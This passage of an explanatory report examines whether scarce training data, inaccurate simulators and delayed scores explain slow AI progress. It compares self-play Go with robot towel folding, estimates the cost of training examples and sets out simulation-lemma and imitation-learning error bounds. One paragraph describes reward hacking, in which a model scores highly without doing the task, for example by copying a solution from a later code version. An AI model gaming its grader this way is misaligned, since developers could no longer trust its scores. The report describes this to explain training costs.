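# Scarce data, missing simulators and the sim-to-real gap as causes of slow AI progress

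## How AI systems learn from feedback, and what a stall is

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves by adjusting itself to examples and scores, instead of following rules that people wrote. Such programs have improved much faster at some kinds of work than at others. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that DeepMind's program AlphaZero started from random moves and within 24 hours of training played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. Robots that handle cloth, pegs or blocks have improved far more slowly. In *RoboICL* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot on tasks such as folding a towel and fitting a peg into a hole. When the robot had no demonstrations to copy, 11 of 15 trials earned no credit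 for progress, though it sometimes lifted a corner of the towel.

Many researchers trace the difference to practice. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and read off each result. A robot has to move real objects in real time, and somebody has to judge whether it succeeded. Put exactly, the hypothesis is this:

AI progress stalls in domains where training examples are scarce, simulators are missing or inaccurate, or scores arrive late, because the learner gets too little reliable feedback for each month of effort.

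In this report, a stall is a period of years in which the best AI system in a domain stays below top human skill despite sustained effort. A training example is one unit a system learns from, such as a labelled image, a demonstrated motion or a finished game with its result. "Slow feedback" means any shortage the hypothesis describes, whether it comes from scarce examples, a bad simulator or a score that arrives late.

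### Where the learning signal comes from

A learning system produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. People can teach it this policy by demonstrating the behavior, by judging the system's attempts, or by building something that scores them automatically.

Imitation learning is learning from recorded human behaviour. The policy analyst Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, counts the basic training of language models as imitation learning, because the model learns to predict the next piece of human-written text. The original AlphaGo relied largely on millions of moves by human experts. In robotics, the usual method is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records its motions. Copying has a limit, which Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, call an "imitation ceiling". A system trained this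 way inherits the demonstrator's habits and mistakes, and people who steer a robot through a laggy interface tend to move slowly and cautiously.

Expert labels are judgements that people attach to recordings, as when a radiologist marks a tumour on a scan. They can also grade behaviour. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of moments in recordings of a robot folding towels and mark whether it had advanced (+1), slipped back (−1) or made no real progress (0). Annotators were inconsistent under the more usual practice, which was to score every video frame from 0 to 1 for progress through the task. A neural network trained on the simpler labels then graded the remaining recordings.

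Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the standard definition: the learner seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R_t is the score at step t, and γ is a discount factor (at least 0, below 1) that makes later scores count for less. Nothing in the formula requires a score at every step, and in many tasks every R is zero until the end. Toner describes how developers apply the method to language models. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and training makes similar chains more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong. When a program can compute the score, which researchers call a verifiable reward, computing power becomes the main limit on practice. When a person has to grade each attempt, the model gets as many attempts as the developer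 can pay graders for. Toner adds that prediction of human text tends to converge on human-level performance, whereas training against an automatic score has no such stopping point.

### A Go board and a towel

AlphaZero is about as pure a case of reinforcement learning as exists. Its neural network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each possible move, *p*, together with a forecast of the final result, *v*. Before each move the program searches through simulated continuations, guided by the network, and arrives at a better-informed set of move probabilities, *π*. It plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules then fix the result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

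(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalizes wrong forecasts of the result. The middle term pulls the network's initial choice of moves towards those favored by the search, and the last keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network then plays the next games. In Go, AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after eight hours of training, with 5,000 specialized chips generating games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, needed about five million games over a couple of days to reach a superhuman level.

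All of these games were played in software, without a physical board or stones. The Educating Silicon essay *Where is the world rich in feedback?* gives several reasons such self-play works so well. The game is its own perfect simulator and takes little computation to run, most games have a winner, and the opponents are evenly matched, so nearly every game is at the limit of the learner's ability. The essay warns against expecting an equivalent everywhere else.

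The towel-folding robot of Lei and colleagues, a pair of arms with grippers, also learned by trial and error, but it needed human demonstrations first. Operators recorded 400 of them over five hours. The resulting policy then made 896 attempts in batches, with an update from the stored recordings after each batch, and 654 more while training ran at the same time. A supervisor watched and pressed a key when the towel was properly folded. The key press was the only reward for success, and the robot received small penalties for taking too long and for jerky motion. The towel had to go back to a starting position after each attempt, and Lei and colleagues name these resets as a remaining bottleneck. Other laboratories have the same problem with T-shirts. *ALOE* (2026) gives its method as "Human reset", and *WARP-RM* (2026) leaves the time people spend resetting out of its count of folds per hour.

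The better of two policies trained only by imitation folded the towel in 34 of 50 trials, and the final policy folded it in all 250 of its trials. The final policy's success rate fell to 80% on a towel of a new shape. A policy can therefore learn to handle cloth, but this one had much less practice than AlphaGo Zero had at Go. It trained on 1,950 episodes, including demonstrations, while AlphaGo Zero played roughly 2,500 times as many games.

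The robot's feedback is not particularly late. The 654 final attempts took 8.5 hours, about 47 seconds each, and the result came at the end of each attempt, as it does in Go. But the robot can't easily run many attempts in parallel, because ten thousand simultaneous attempts would require ten thousand towels and many supervisors.

### Scarce examples, bad simulators and late scores

The towel example shows why the three conditions in the hypothesis need to be considered separately. They often occur together, and people often speak of them as one thing, but each can hold a learner back on its own.

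Training examples can be scarce even for tasks that don't involve the physical world. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's blog post about a talk by Jason Wei, a researcher who co-created OpenAI's o1 model, mentions that systems able to solve olympiad mathematics struggle to translate Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. The post treats this as a problem of checking answers. Scarce data seems at least as plausible an explanation, because very little Tlingit text exists to learn from, while a fluent speaker could judge a translated sentence in moments and there are no physics to simulate. A robot can also have many recordings but few of the situation it is in. In the trials of *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026), towels slipped or wrinkled into states that the training data rarely covered,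 and the robot hesitated or stopped.

A bad simulator creates the opposite problem, because its examples are easy to generate but wrong. Simulators score each attempt immediately, and modern software runs thousands of simulated robots at once. But Aljalbout and colleagues observe that simulators commonly reduce the contact between two objects to a few points and simplify friction, while real materials deform, stick and slip. Training can then produce a policy that does well only because it exploits the simulator's mistakes.

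The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments in physics, sensing, motors and system design. The performance gap is the difference between a particular policy's expected scores in simulation and in reality, |J_sim − J_real|. Usage varies, and the dissertation *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) traces "reality gap" to work by Jakobi in 1997 but applies it to the drop in performance. The distinction matters because a policy that tolerates differences between the environments can have a small performance gap even when the reality gap is large. No simulator is perfect, so any policy that transfers must tolerate some differences.

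Lacking a simulator is different from having a wrong one, and may do no harm by itself. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a person looking at an advertisement, but according to Educating Silicon, click-through rates are still among the best sources of feedback outside games, mathematics and code, because real clicks are plentiful and arrive fast. The lack of a simulator does harm when real attempts are expensive, dangerous or slow.

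Delayed feedback can slow a learner down even when it has plenty of subjects to learn from. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. The diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. A trial could enrol thousands of people at once, and there would be no reality gap because they would be real people eating real food, but it would still take years.

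Feedback delay, the time between an action and the score that shows whether it worked, also comes in two forms. Delay in clock time limits how many attempts fit into a year. Delay in steps makes it hard to tell which action led to the result. In Go, for example, around 200 moves separate the first stone from the result, even if a computer plays them quickly. An accurate simulator fixes delay in clock time because it can run faster than real life, but it doesn't reduce delay in steps. Mao and colleagues faced delay in steps in their eight-stage towel task, where a single success-or-failure score at the end gives little guidance about what to change.

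### Wei's verifier's law

Wei's 2025 essay states the hypothesis most clearly. It starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes many attempts to solve but only a moment to check. Preparation can make checking easier still, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a set of tests for a program. Wei argues that being able to verify solutions amounts to being able to build an environment for reinforcement learning, and derives a "verifier's law" from this. Under this law, the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

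Verifiability, for Wei, consists of five properties. Go and the towel compare as follows.

| Property | A finished game of Go | A folded towel |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | The rules fix the winner | People have to agree on what counts as neat |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | A program scores the board at once | A glance is enough |
| Scalable: many checks can run at the same time | Thousands of chips work in parallel | Each robot needs someone watching |
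| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | The result contains no error | Supervisors can misjudge or disagree |
| Continuous reward: one can rank solutions by quality | Win or loss only | Success or failure only, unless someone labels partial progress |

Having an objectively correct answer is easy to confuse with being quick to check. Toner points out that whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. A poem written to fit set constraints can be checked quickly even though it has no single correct form. Go does not provide a continuous reward by itself, and neither do most benchmarks, but Wei replies that one can be made by averaging yes-or-no results over many examples.

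Wei attributes the law to the amount of learning per unit of time. When all five properties hold, training can make many small corrections to the network, each carrying a lot of information. Wei therefore calls speed of iteration "critical" in the physical world and says it is why digital progress has been so much faster than physical progress. The five properties describe only how hard it is to check a finished attempt, and a folded towel can be checked quickly. Iteration also includes making the attempt and clearing up after it. In *Verifiability*, a short essay that Willison (2025) quoted on 16 November of that year, Karpathy accounts for these steps by requiring an environment that can be reset, is efficient enough to allow many attempts, and can reward each attempt automatically.

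Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains few cases that could show the law failing.

### Necessary, sufficient, or the best predictor

Whether a domain is stalled depends partly on how broadly it is defined. A robot has folded one familiar towel on a laboratory table 250 times without a failure, so that task is hardly stalled any more. Doing a household's laundry as well as a practised person is a broader domain, and the towel result doesn't show whether it is stalled. Lei and colleagues did race their robot against people, but the task was pushing a block into a slot, and the people were steering a robot too. In a stalled domain,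 scores can still rise every year while the best system remains below the best humans.

The hypothesis also comes in different strengths, and different evidence would sink each of them.

If slow feedback is *necessary* for a stall, then no domain stalls without it. The second part of Wei's law, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, implies something close to this, since any solvable task that AI keeps failing at must then be hard to verify. A long stall in a domain with quick, cheap and accurate scores would count against the claim, and Go before AlphaGo is an obvious candidate. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that no scientist had found hand-written rules of thumb that worked for Go. Such cases don't contradict the law as worded, because it sets no deadline and exempts impossible tasks. Elsewhere in the essay, Wei makes a bolder, checkable prediction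 that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years.

If slow feedback is *sufficient* to cause a stall, every domain with slow feedback stalls. One domain where AI passed the best humans despite scarce examples or late scores would refute this. Wei calls ease of training "proportional" to verifiability, but gives no units for either, and "rises with" is probably the fairer reading. Taken literally, "proportional" would imply that slow feedback is sufficient in the extreme case, since a task with no verifiability would have no ease of training. Karpathy explicitly allows that a system may manage an unverifiable task through imitation, or through generalization, where skill learned on one task carries over to another. How far skill carries over is one of Toner's two big questions.

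Karpathy's own, more modest claim is that verifiability is the "most predictive feature" of what AI will automate. Feedback could be the best single predictor of how long stalls last despite exceptions in both directions, but it would have to predict their length across many domains better than any other single feature does. Educating Silicon suggests one alternative in a footnote, the error rate that a task can tolerate. A good predictor may also be a poor explanation. Toner thinks automatic grading is the main reason developers trained their reasoning models so heavily on mathematics and code, but also mentions that coding is lucrative and that AI companies are full of people who know how to do it. If money and expertise go to the same domains that have fast feedback, those domains would progress faster than others even if feedback speed mattered less than Wei supposes.

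## What one training example costs

Developers can generate some training examples by leaving computers to run overnight. Others require a specialist's time, a robot and its operator, or doctors who follow a patient for years.

| One training example | Money | Time to obtain it | Examples per day | Who or what supplies the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-play game of Go | Under ten cents | About 0.05 seconds on average, with many games running at once | About 1.6 million | The rules of the game |
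| One step of a simulated robot | Less than a millionth of a dollar | About 0.02 milliseconds on average, with 1,000 robots on one processor | About 4 billion per processor | A program that reads the simulator's state |
| One attempt at a coding task with an automatic check | $1.50 to $7.50 | Minutes to hours | 130,000 to 670,000 for a developer spending $1 million a day | Tests or an answer key |
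| A new task written by an expert | Usually $200 to $2,000 | Several rounds of writing and checking | As many as reviewers can check | A grader that comes with the task |
| An hour of teleoperation | Perhaps $100 to $1,100 | An hour of a robot and its operator | Eight per operator | The operator or a reviewer |
| An hour of first-person human video | A worker's wage and a share of a wearable device | An hour | Over 1,400 at one company | Usually nobody, since the system learns to copy the recorded movement |
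| A scan read by a specialist | The specialist's paid time, plus the scan | Minutes or more of reading | Perhaps dozens per specialist | The specialist's judgement |
| A protein structure solved in a laboratory | Staff, materials and instrument time | Often months, sometimes years | Usually less than one per team | Measurements of the protein |
| A clinical-trial outcome | Recruiting, treating and following a patient | Months to years | None until follow-up ends, then many together | What happens to the patient |

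### Games, simulations and code

The Go figures come from AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games in about three days. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, also mentions millions of games a day in Automated's podcast interview *Ken Goldberg* (2025). Even if a day of computing had cost $100,000, each game would have cost about six cents.

Suppose one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI software, simulates 1,000 robots in real time, at 50 steps a second each. It then produces 4.3 billion steps a day. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, a dollar buys 60 million steps. Lei and colleagues' towel-folding robot took about 47 seconds per attempt, or 2,350 steps. The thousand simulated robots could make 1.8 million such attempts in a day for $72, while one real robot that never paused could make about 1,800. Cloth takes more computing to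 simulate than a rigid object, so a realistic towel would cost more. The attempts are also useful only if the simulated towel behaves like a real one.

A language model's attempts are more expensive because it may write hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) while working on one problem. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, priced these at $15 per million, the rate customers paid for output from the model Grok 4. They expected attempts at the most advanced tasks, which then averaged about 100,000 tokens ($1.50), to average half a million ($7.50) within a year. Training compares many attempts at the same task. At $7.50 each, 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, would cost $480 in computing, and a task that developers reuse five times would cost $2,400.

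These figures are probably on the high side, since the price customers pay presumably includes a profit. Erdil and colleagues also have a financial interest in their conclusion that developers should spend more on each task, because their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks.

For the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them. Several put the cost of writing one task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. The practice software around the task costs extra. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts a replica of a website at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product like Slack. Hundreds of tasks can share one replica, so a $20,000 replica shared by 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights multiply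 the price by four or five.

Because grading is automatic, developers can reuse a task many times, which makes even expert work fairly cheap per attempt. If they run a $1,000 task 64 times in each of five training runs, the task adds about $3 to the cost of each attempt.

Many systems can train on the same labelled medical scan, although specialists may disagree about what it shows. But checking a system's diagnosis of a new patient requires a new reading by a specialist. Protein structures take even longer to determine, because a team has to produce and purify the protein before measuring it. A clinical trial of 1,000 patients gives 1,000 examples of how a patient responds, but only one example of whether a proposed drug works, so a system that proposes drugs would need many trials to learn from its mistakes.

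### Robot hours and human hours

In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that every eight hours of teleoperation gives just eight hours of data. Teleoperation has no equivalent of a task that can be reused to generate more data.

In *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, an IBM article by Davison, the researcher Karl Pertsch says that the largest datasets in robotics research held a few tens of hours around 2023. Pertsch helped organize Open X-Embodiment, which pooled about 2,000 hours of recordings from 21 institutions and 22 kinds of robot. Most of the recordings came from tidy laboratories, but for one large component, DROID, 50 people on three continents recorded robots in more realistic places, including students' homes. One of Pertsch's colleagues spent a lot of time driving the robots around in rented vans.

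Companies have since collected far more. The startup Physical Intelligence recorded 10,000 hours in under a year, and Scale AI, a data supplier, told Davison that it had collected over 100,000 hours in 2025 with remote operators and autonomous robots. In China, The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* reports that 64 humanoid-robot training centres were operating by April 2026. One in Beijing has a planned investment of 700 million yuan (US$104 million). Zhang's *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026) reports that a different Beijing centre, with more than 150 robots, had delivered nearly 30,000 hours by September. A centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to Global Times' *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). If the trainers work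 eight-hour shifts, each produces about one piece a minute.

Academic researchers can use only a small part of this data. *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, a September 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks at 3,500 hours.

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, gives a rough guess of $1 billion for running 1,000 robots for a year on varied tasks. That is $1 million per robot, or $114 an hour if the robots never stop. The author also assumes that robots will gather useful data only about a tenth of the time, which raises the cost to over $1,100 per useful hour. Both figures rest on one person's guess, and teleoperation on simple fixed arms may well be cheaper.

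Recording people instead of robots avoids the cost of the robot. In April 2026, the company Generalist said that the data for its base models came from low-cost devices worn by people, with no robot data at all, and called large teleoperation datasets "expensive and difficult to scale". It had by then collected more than half a million hours of manipulation data, up from the 270,000 hours that *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported in November 2025, when the company was adding over 10,000 hours a week.

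Others have collected even more human data. Maniformer, a Shanghai startup, has over a million hours and has delivered more than 20,000 wearable recorders, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*. If all of them recorded for eight hours a day, they would produce another million hours in about a week, so the hardware is probably no longer the limit. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a collection of similar size and has released a tenth of it (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). The startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the cleaners and sell the recordings, though according to Understanding AI this may have been partly a gimmick.

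### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of how far robotics lags behind language in training data comes from Goldberg (2025), in the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. Goldberg measures both text and robot data in hours, building on an idea by Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence.

The first step is to convert text into reading time. A training set of 11 trillion words is about 15 trillion tokens if a token averages three-quarters of a word. At 250 words a minute, reading it takes 44 billion minutes, or about 84,000 years without sleep. In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), Goldberg uses 238 words a minute, which would give 88,000 years, but he puts the total at 100,000. In the Automated interview, the figure is 1.2 billion hours, or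 120,000 years, for the data used to train a large model that handles both text and images.

In the second step, Goldberg converts robot data by counting Physical Intelligence's 10,000 hours as one year. A calendar year has 8,766 hours, but this doesn't affect the ratio, which is 1.2 billion divided by 10,000, or 120,000. In the last step, Goldberg uses the ratio to forecast that robots will need about 100,000 years to match the data language models have, if they produce one year of data per year.

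Goldberg doesn't believe the forecast. He calls the comparison "somewhat naive" in one interview and says in another that he is "sort of exaggerating to make a point". The forecast is still worth testing because people often quote the number without these caveats, and some of its steps are much better supported than others.

The forecast is the weakest step, because data collection has become much faster. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from package-sorting machines. *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the total as 200,000 hours. Using a million hours of human recordings instead lowers the ratio from 120,000 to 1,200, if recordings of people can substitute for recordings of robots.

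The pace of growth matters more than the current total. Generalist's total grew by about 230,000 hours between November and April, or roughly 10,000 hours a week. At that steady rate, a single company would need about 2,300 years to reach 1.2 billion hours. But if the largest collection doubled every year from one million hours, it would pass 1.2 billion in a little over ten years. Maniformer's chairman expects 10 million hours and eventually 100 million, without giving dates.

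Years are also a misleading unit for work that many people can do at once. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year would need 600,000 years to record 1.2 billion hours, but 600,000 operators would need one year. At the $114 an hour derived above, the recordings would cost about $137 billion, or ten times that if only a tenth of the time is useful. So the shortage of robot data is largely a matter of money, whereas more money can't shorten the follow-up in a clinical trial.

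### Is an hour of motion worth an hour of reading?

Goldberg's comparison also assumes that a learner gets as much from an hour of robot motion as from an hour of text, but there is no particular reason to expect this. An hour of reading at Goldberg's speed contains about 19,000 tokens. A robot's camera taking 10 images a second records 36,000 in an hour, and a model would typically represent each with hundreds of tokens.

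Most of those tokens repeat information from the previous image, so *It Can Think* counts only one useful token per image. This greatly increases the amount of recording needed to match 15 trillion tokens of text.

| What an hour of robot data is worth | Tokens per hour | Years of recording needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same as an hour of reading | 19,000 | 90,000 |
| One useful token per image | 36,000 | 48,000 |
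| One useful token per image, but only a tenth of the hour useful | 3,600 | 475,000 |
| 300 tokens per image | 10.8 million | 160 |

The most generous assumption, that every image is worth 300 tokens, is hard to believe. Under it, Generalist's half a million hours would amount to more than five trillion tokens, over twice the two trillion used to train Llama 2, a language model released in 2023. Yet Generalist claims mastery only of "simple physical tasks" and acknowledges that its model can't do everything the company has tried. The other three assumptions are defensible, but they differ by a factor of ten.

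The text side of the comparison also varies. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) puts the training data of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens, so 15 trillion is modest. Epoch AI estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text exist, and by Goldberg's method a person would need 1.8 million years to read it all. A robot might need far less data to fold laundry, since much of what a chatbot learns from text, such as law or French history, has little to do with handling cloth. Goldberg instead expects robots to need more data than chatbots because motion is more complex. There is little evidence for either view yet.

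It Can Think gives a far more optimistic estimate than Goldberg. It calculates that one robot would need about 70,000 years to collect as much useful data as Llama 2's two trillion training tokens, and that a thousand robots would need 70 years. The author then assumes that each year of robot data can be supplemented with ten years of simulation and that human video reduces the need by another factor of ten, which cuts the 70 years to 0.7. The same calculation for 15 trillion tokens gives a little over five years.

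Dividing by the number of robots is reasonable, provided that they do different things. The two factors of ten have much weaker support. They come from studies that mixed a little real robot data with a lot of simulated or human data, and we can't tell from the proportions how much real data the other data replaced. The author admits that the reductions may not combine, and that robots could need much more real data if the contact between gripper and object turns out to be the hard part.

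### Cost per useful example

An hour of data can be cheap and still be a bad purchase. What matters to a developer is closer to this:

cost per useful example = cost per hour ÷ (examples per hour × share of examples that teach something new)

Ambi's machines do very well on the first two terms. They sorted 100 million packages in 200,000 hours, or about 500 an hour, and customers paid for the machines because they wanted packages sorted. Pertsch expects the cost of robot data to fall quickly once other robots can also earn money while they collect it. But they first have to work well enough for customers to buy them, and Goldberg says Ambi's system reached that point when more than 90% of its picks succeeded.

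Working robots do badly on the third term. A machine that sorts packages all day mostly records more packages, and most industrial robots have even less variety, because they repeat the same weld or spray the same part. The cheapest hours therefore tend to be the most repetitive. Ambi trained a large model on 1% of its data, about 80 days' worth, and Goldberg reports that it picks more accurately than the previous model. It is unclear how much the remaining 99% would add. Generalist concluded from its own comparisons of training data that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

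The objects researchers choose for laboratory tests can leave out those a robot will handle at work. Before Ambi existed, Goldberg's group tested its picking system on toys, visitors' car keys and strangely shaped 3D-printed objects. They hardly tried bags, which turned out to be extremely common in shipping. If the suction cup lands on a fold in a loose bag, the fold opens as the robot lifts the bag, and the bag drops. For this problem, an hour of recordings with bags was more useful than many hours with toys.

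Internet video is the extreme case of data that is cheap per hour but yields little useful training. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. But researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat video, so most of it is of limited use to a robot. Wearable recorders solve part of the problem. NVIDIA's collection includes head and hand tracking, which makes it easier to translate a person's movements into a robot's. But O'Shei notes that video of human hands still lacks data on touch and the forces at a robot's joints. Developers therefore combine human data with robot data. For each task it demonstrated in 2026, Generalist added about an hour of robot data to its half a million hours of human data. If this works for harder tasks, the cost of robot hours will matter much less than Goldberg's comparison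 implies.

Automatically graded tasks can waste money too. Barber and Denain's interviewees worry most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the code. If the grader rewards the trick, the model learns to use it, and one founder said that preventing this takes many rounds of checking.

A sound task can also be too hard or too easy. Training works by comparing attempts, so if all of them fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing about which approach is better. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, a batch of 64 independent attempts has about a 27% chance (0.98⁶⁴) of failing completely, which would waste the $480 of computing spent on it. At a success rate of 0.5%, nearly three-quarters of batches would fail completely.

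One interviewee suggested discarding a training task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Expert-written tasks therefore lose their value as the model improves, and the developer has to keep buying harder ones, an expense AlphaZero's developers avoided by using self-play.

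## Theory: how small errors in simulation and imitation grow

A robot can learn the wrong behavior from practicing in simulation. Theorists have shown that a policy's possible loss grows faster than the length of the task, both when its simulator is slightly wrong at every step and when it copies people almost perfectly.

### Defining the two gaps

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap mainly into a dynamics gap and a perception gap. The dynamics gap measures errors about what happens next:

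G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Here *s* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, *a* is an action, and *T* gives the probability of each possible next state. *D* is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and *E* averages *D* over the states and actions that occur in reality. The perception gap has the same form, but compares what simulated and real sensors would report in the same state.

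The performance gap for a particular policy, |J_sim − J_real|, can stay small even when the simulator is poor. An error about a corner of the table that the robot never reaches adds nothing to the gap. Neither does an error that leads to an equally good state, such as a towel that slides two centimetres further than predicted but is just as easy to fold. A policy that keeps observing the towel can also correct many errors as they happen.

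A small performance gap isn't enough for success, though. A robot that never moves folds no towels in simulation or in reality, so its gap is zero. Aljalbout and colleagues define the goal of transfer as minimizing this gap, which makes sense only for policies that already do well in simulation.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits the gap between a policy's score in a model and its score in reality. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version for a program that builds a model of its environment by exploring. How accurate the model must be to keep the two scores close depends on the number of states and the number of steps, and this accuracy determines how many visits to each state are enough to make the model reliable. When the score is an average per step, the number of visits grows with the fourth power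 of the task's length, so a task twice as long needs up to 16 times as many visits under their guarantee.

The usual modern form appears in Lobel and Parr (2024), *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator gets them right, then for any policy

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

where *V* is the expected discounted score from a given starting state and *γ* is the discount factor. The error *ε* is the difference between the simulated and real probabilities, added up over all possible next states, in the worst case. For example, ε is 0.01 if the real gripper drops the towel on 0.5% of steps and the simulated gripper never does.

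The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. It is squared because the simulator can be wrong at every step, and each error can affect all later steps. Reward errors do less damage because each affects only its own step, so together they add at most ε_R/(1 − γ), where ε_R is the largest reward error.

With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the highest possible score is 100. An ε of 0.001 can then make a policy's real score differ from its simulated score by about 5. Lobel and Parr show that the policy trained in simulation can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice that difference, because the simulated score may be too high for the trained policy and too low for the best one.

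| Error per step, ε | Maximum loss out of 100, usual lemma | Maximum loss out of 100, Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 66 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 99.5 |

At an error of ε = 0.01, the bound from the usual lemma is practically useless, since no policy can lose more than 100 anyway. The lemma overestimates the loss because it adds a new error at every step without limit, so the total misplaced probability eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the simulated and real probabilities, which is multiplied by at least 1 − ε/2 at each step. After 200 steps with the same error, at least about 37% of the overlap remains, whereas the older method leaves none.

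Before the doubling, their bound is the best possible, which they prove with a two-state example. In a version with towels, suppose a gripper earns one point for every step it holds a towel and can't pick the towel up again after dropping it. If it never drops the towel in simulation, its expected score there is 100. If it has a 0.5% chance of dropping the towel at each step in reality, its expected score is 67, about a third lower.

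A hundred steps is also a short task, lasting two seconds if the robot acts 50 times a second. At that rate, Lei and colleagues' towel attempts would take about 2,350 steps. For the usual lemma to guarantee a loss below 10% over an effective horizon that long, ε would have to be no more than about 0.00004.

For simulators learned from recordings, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma with an extra term for how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the recorded behaviour. A model trained on recordings of cautious operators therefore gives weaker guarantees about a fast policy than about a cautious one.

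### Imitation and correction

A policy that copies people can go wrong in a similar way without any simulator. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that an imitator's own actions determine the situations it faces next. This violates the assumption in ordinary supervised learning that training and use involve the same kinds of situation. One mistake can put a robot in a state that no demonstrator visited, where it is likely to make another.

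Suppose the policy chooses the wrong action with probability *ε* in the states an expert visits, and the task has *T* steps that can each cost at most 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 100, the cost of failing at every step.

At this 1% error rate, actual losses can be smaller but still serious. If the first mistake ruins every step from then on, the policy loses an average of 37 steps out of 100. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula from an earlier sequence-prediction example that comes to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, rather than the one mistake a 1% error rate would suggest.

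Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner attempts the task, and an expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner then trains on all the data collected so far and tries again. This reduces the bound on the extra cost to about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound in the example falls from 100 to about 1, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T.

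The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the whole attempt, u may be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. The number of training rounds also grows roughly with uT, which suggests about 100 rounds in the example, and the guarantee for limited data requires more rounds. In the new bound, ε measures error on the states the learner reaches, which may be harder to learn than those in the expert's demonstrations.

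Above all, the method needs an expert to be available throughout training. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, on the video game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could label any number of states. A towel-folding robot needs a person to label its states, so the method replaces some of the demonstrations with another kind of expensive human feedback.

### Copying words and copying movements

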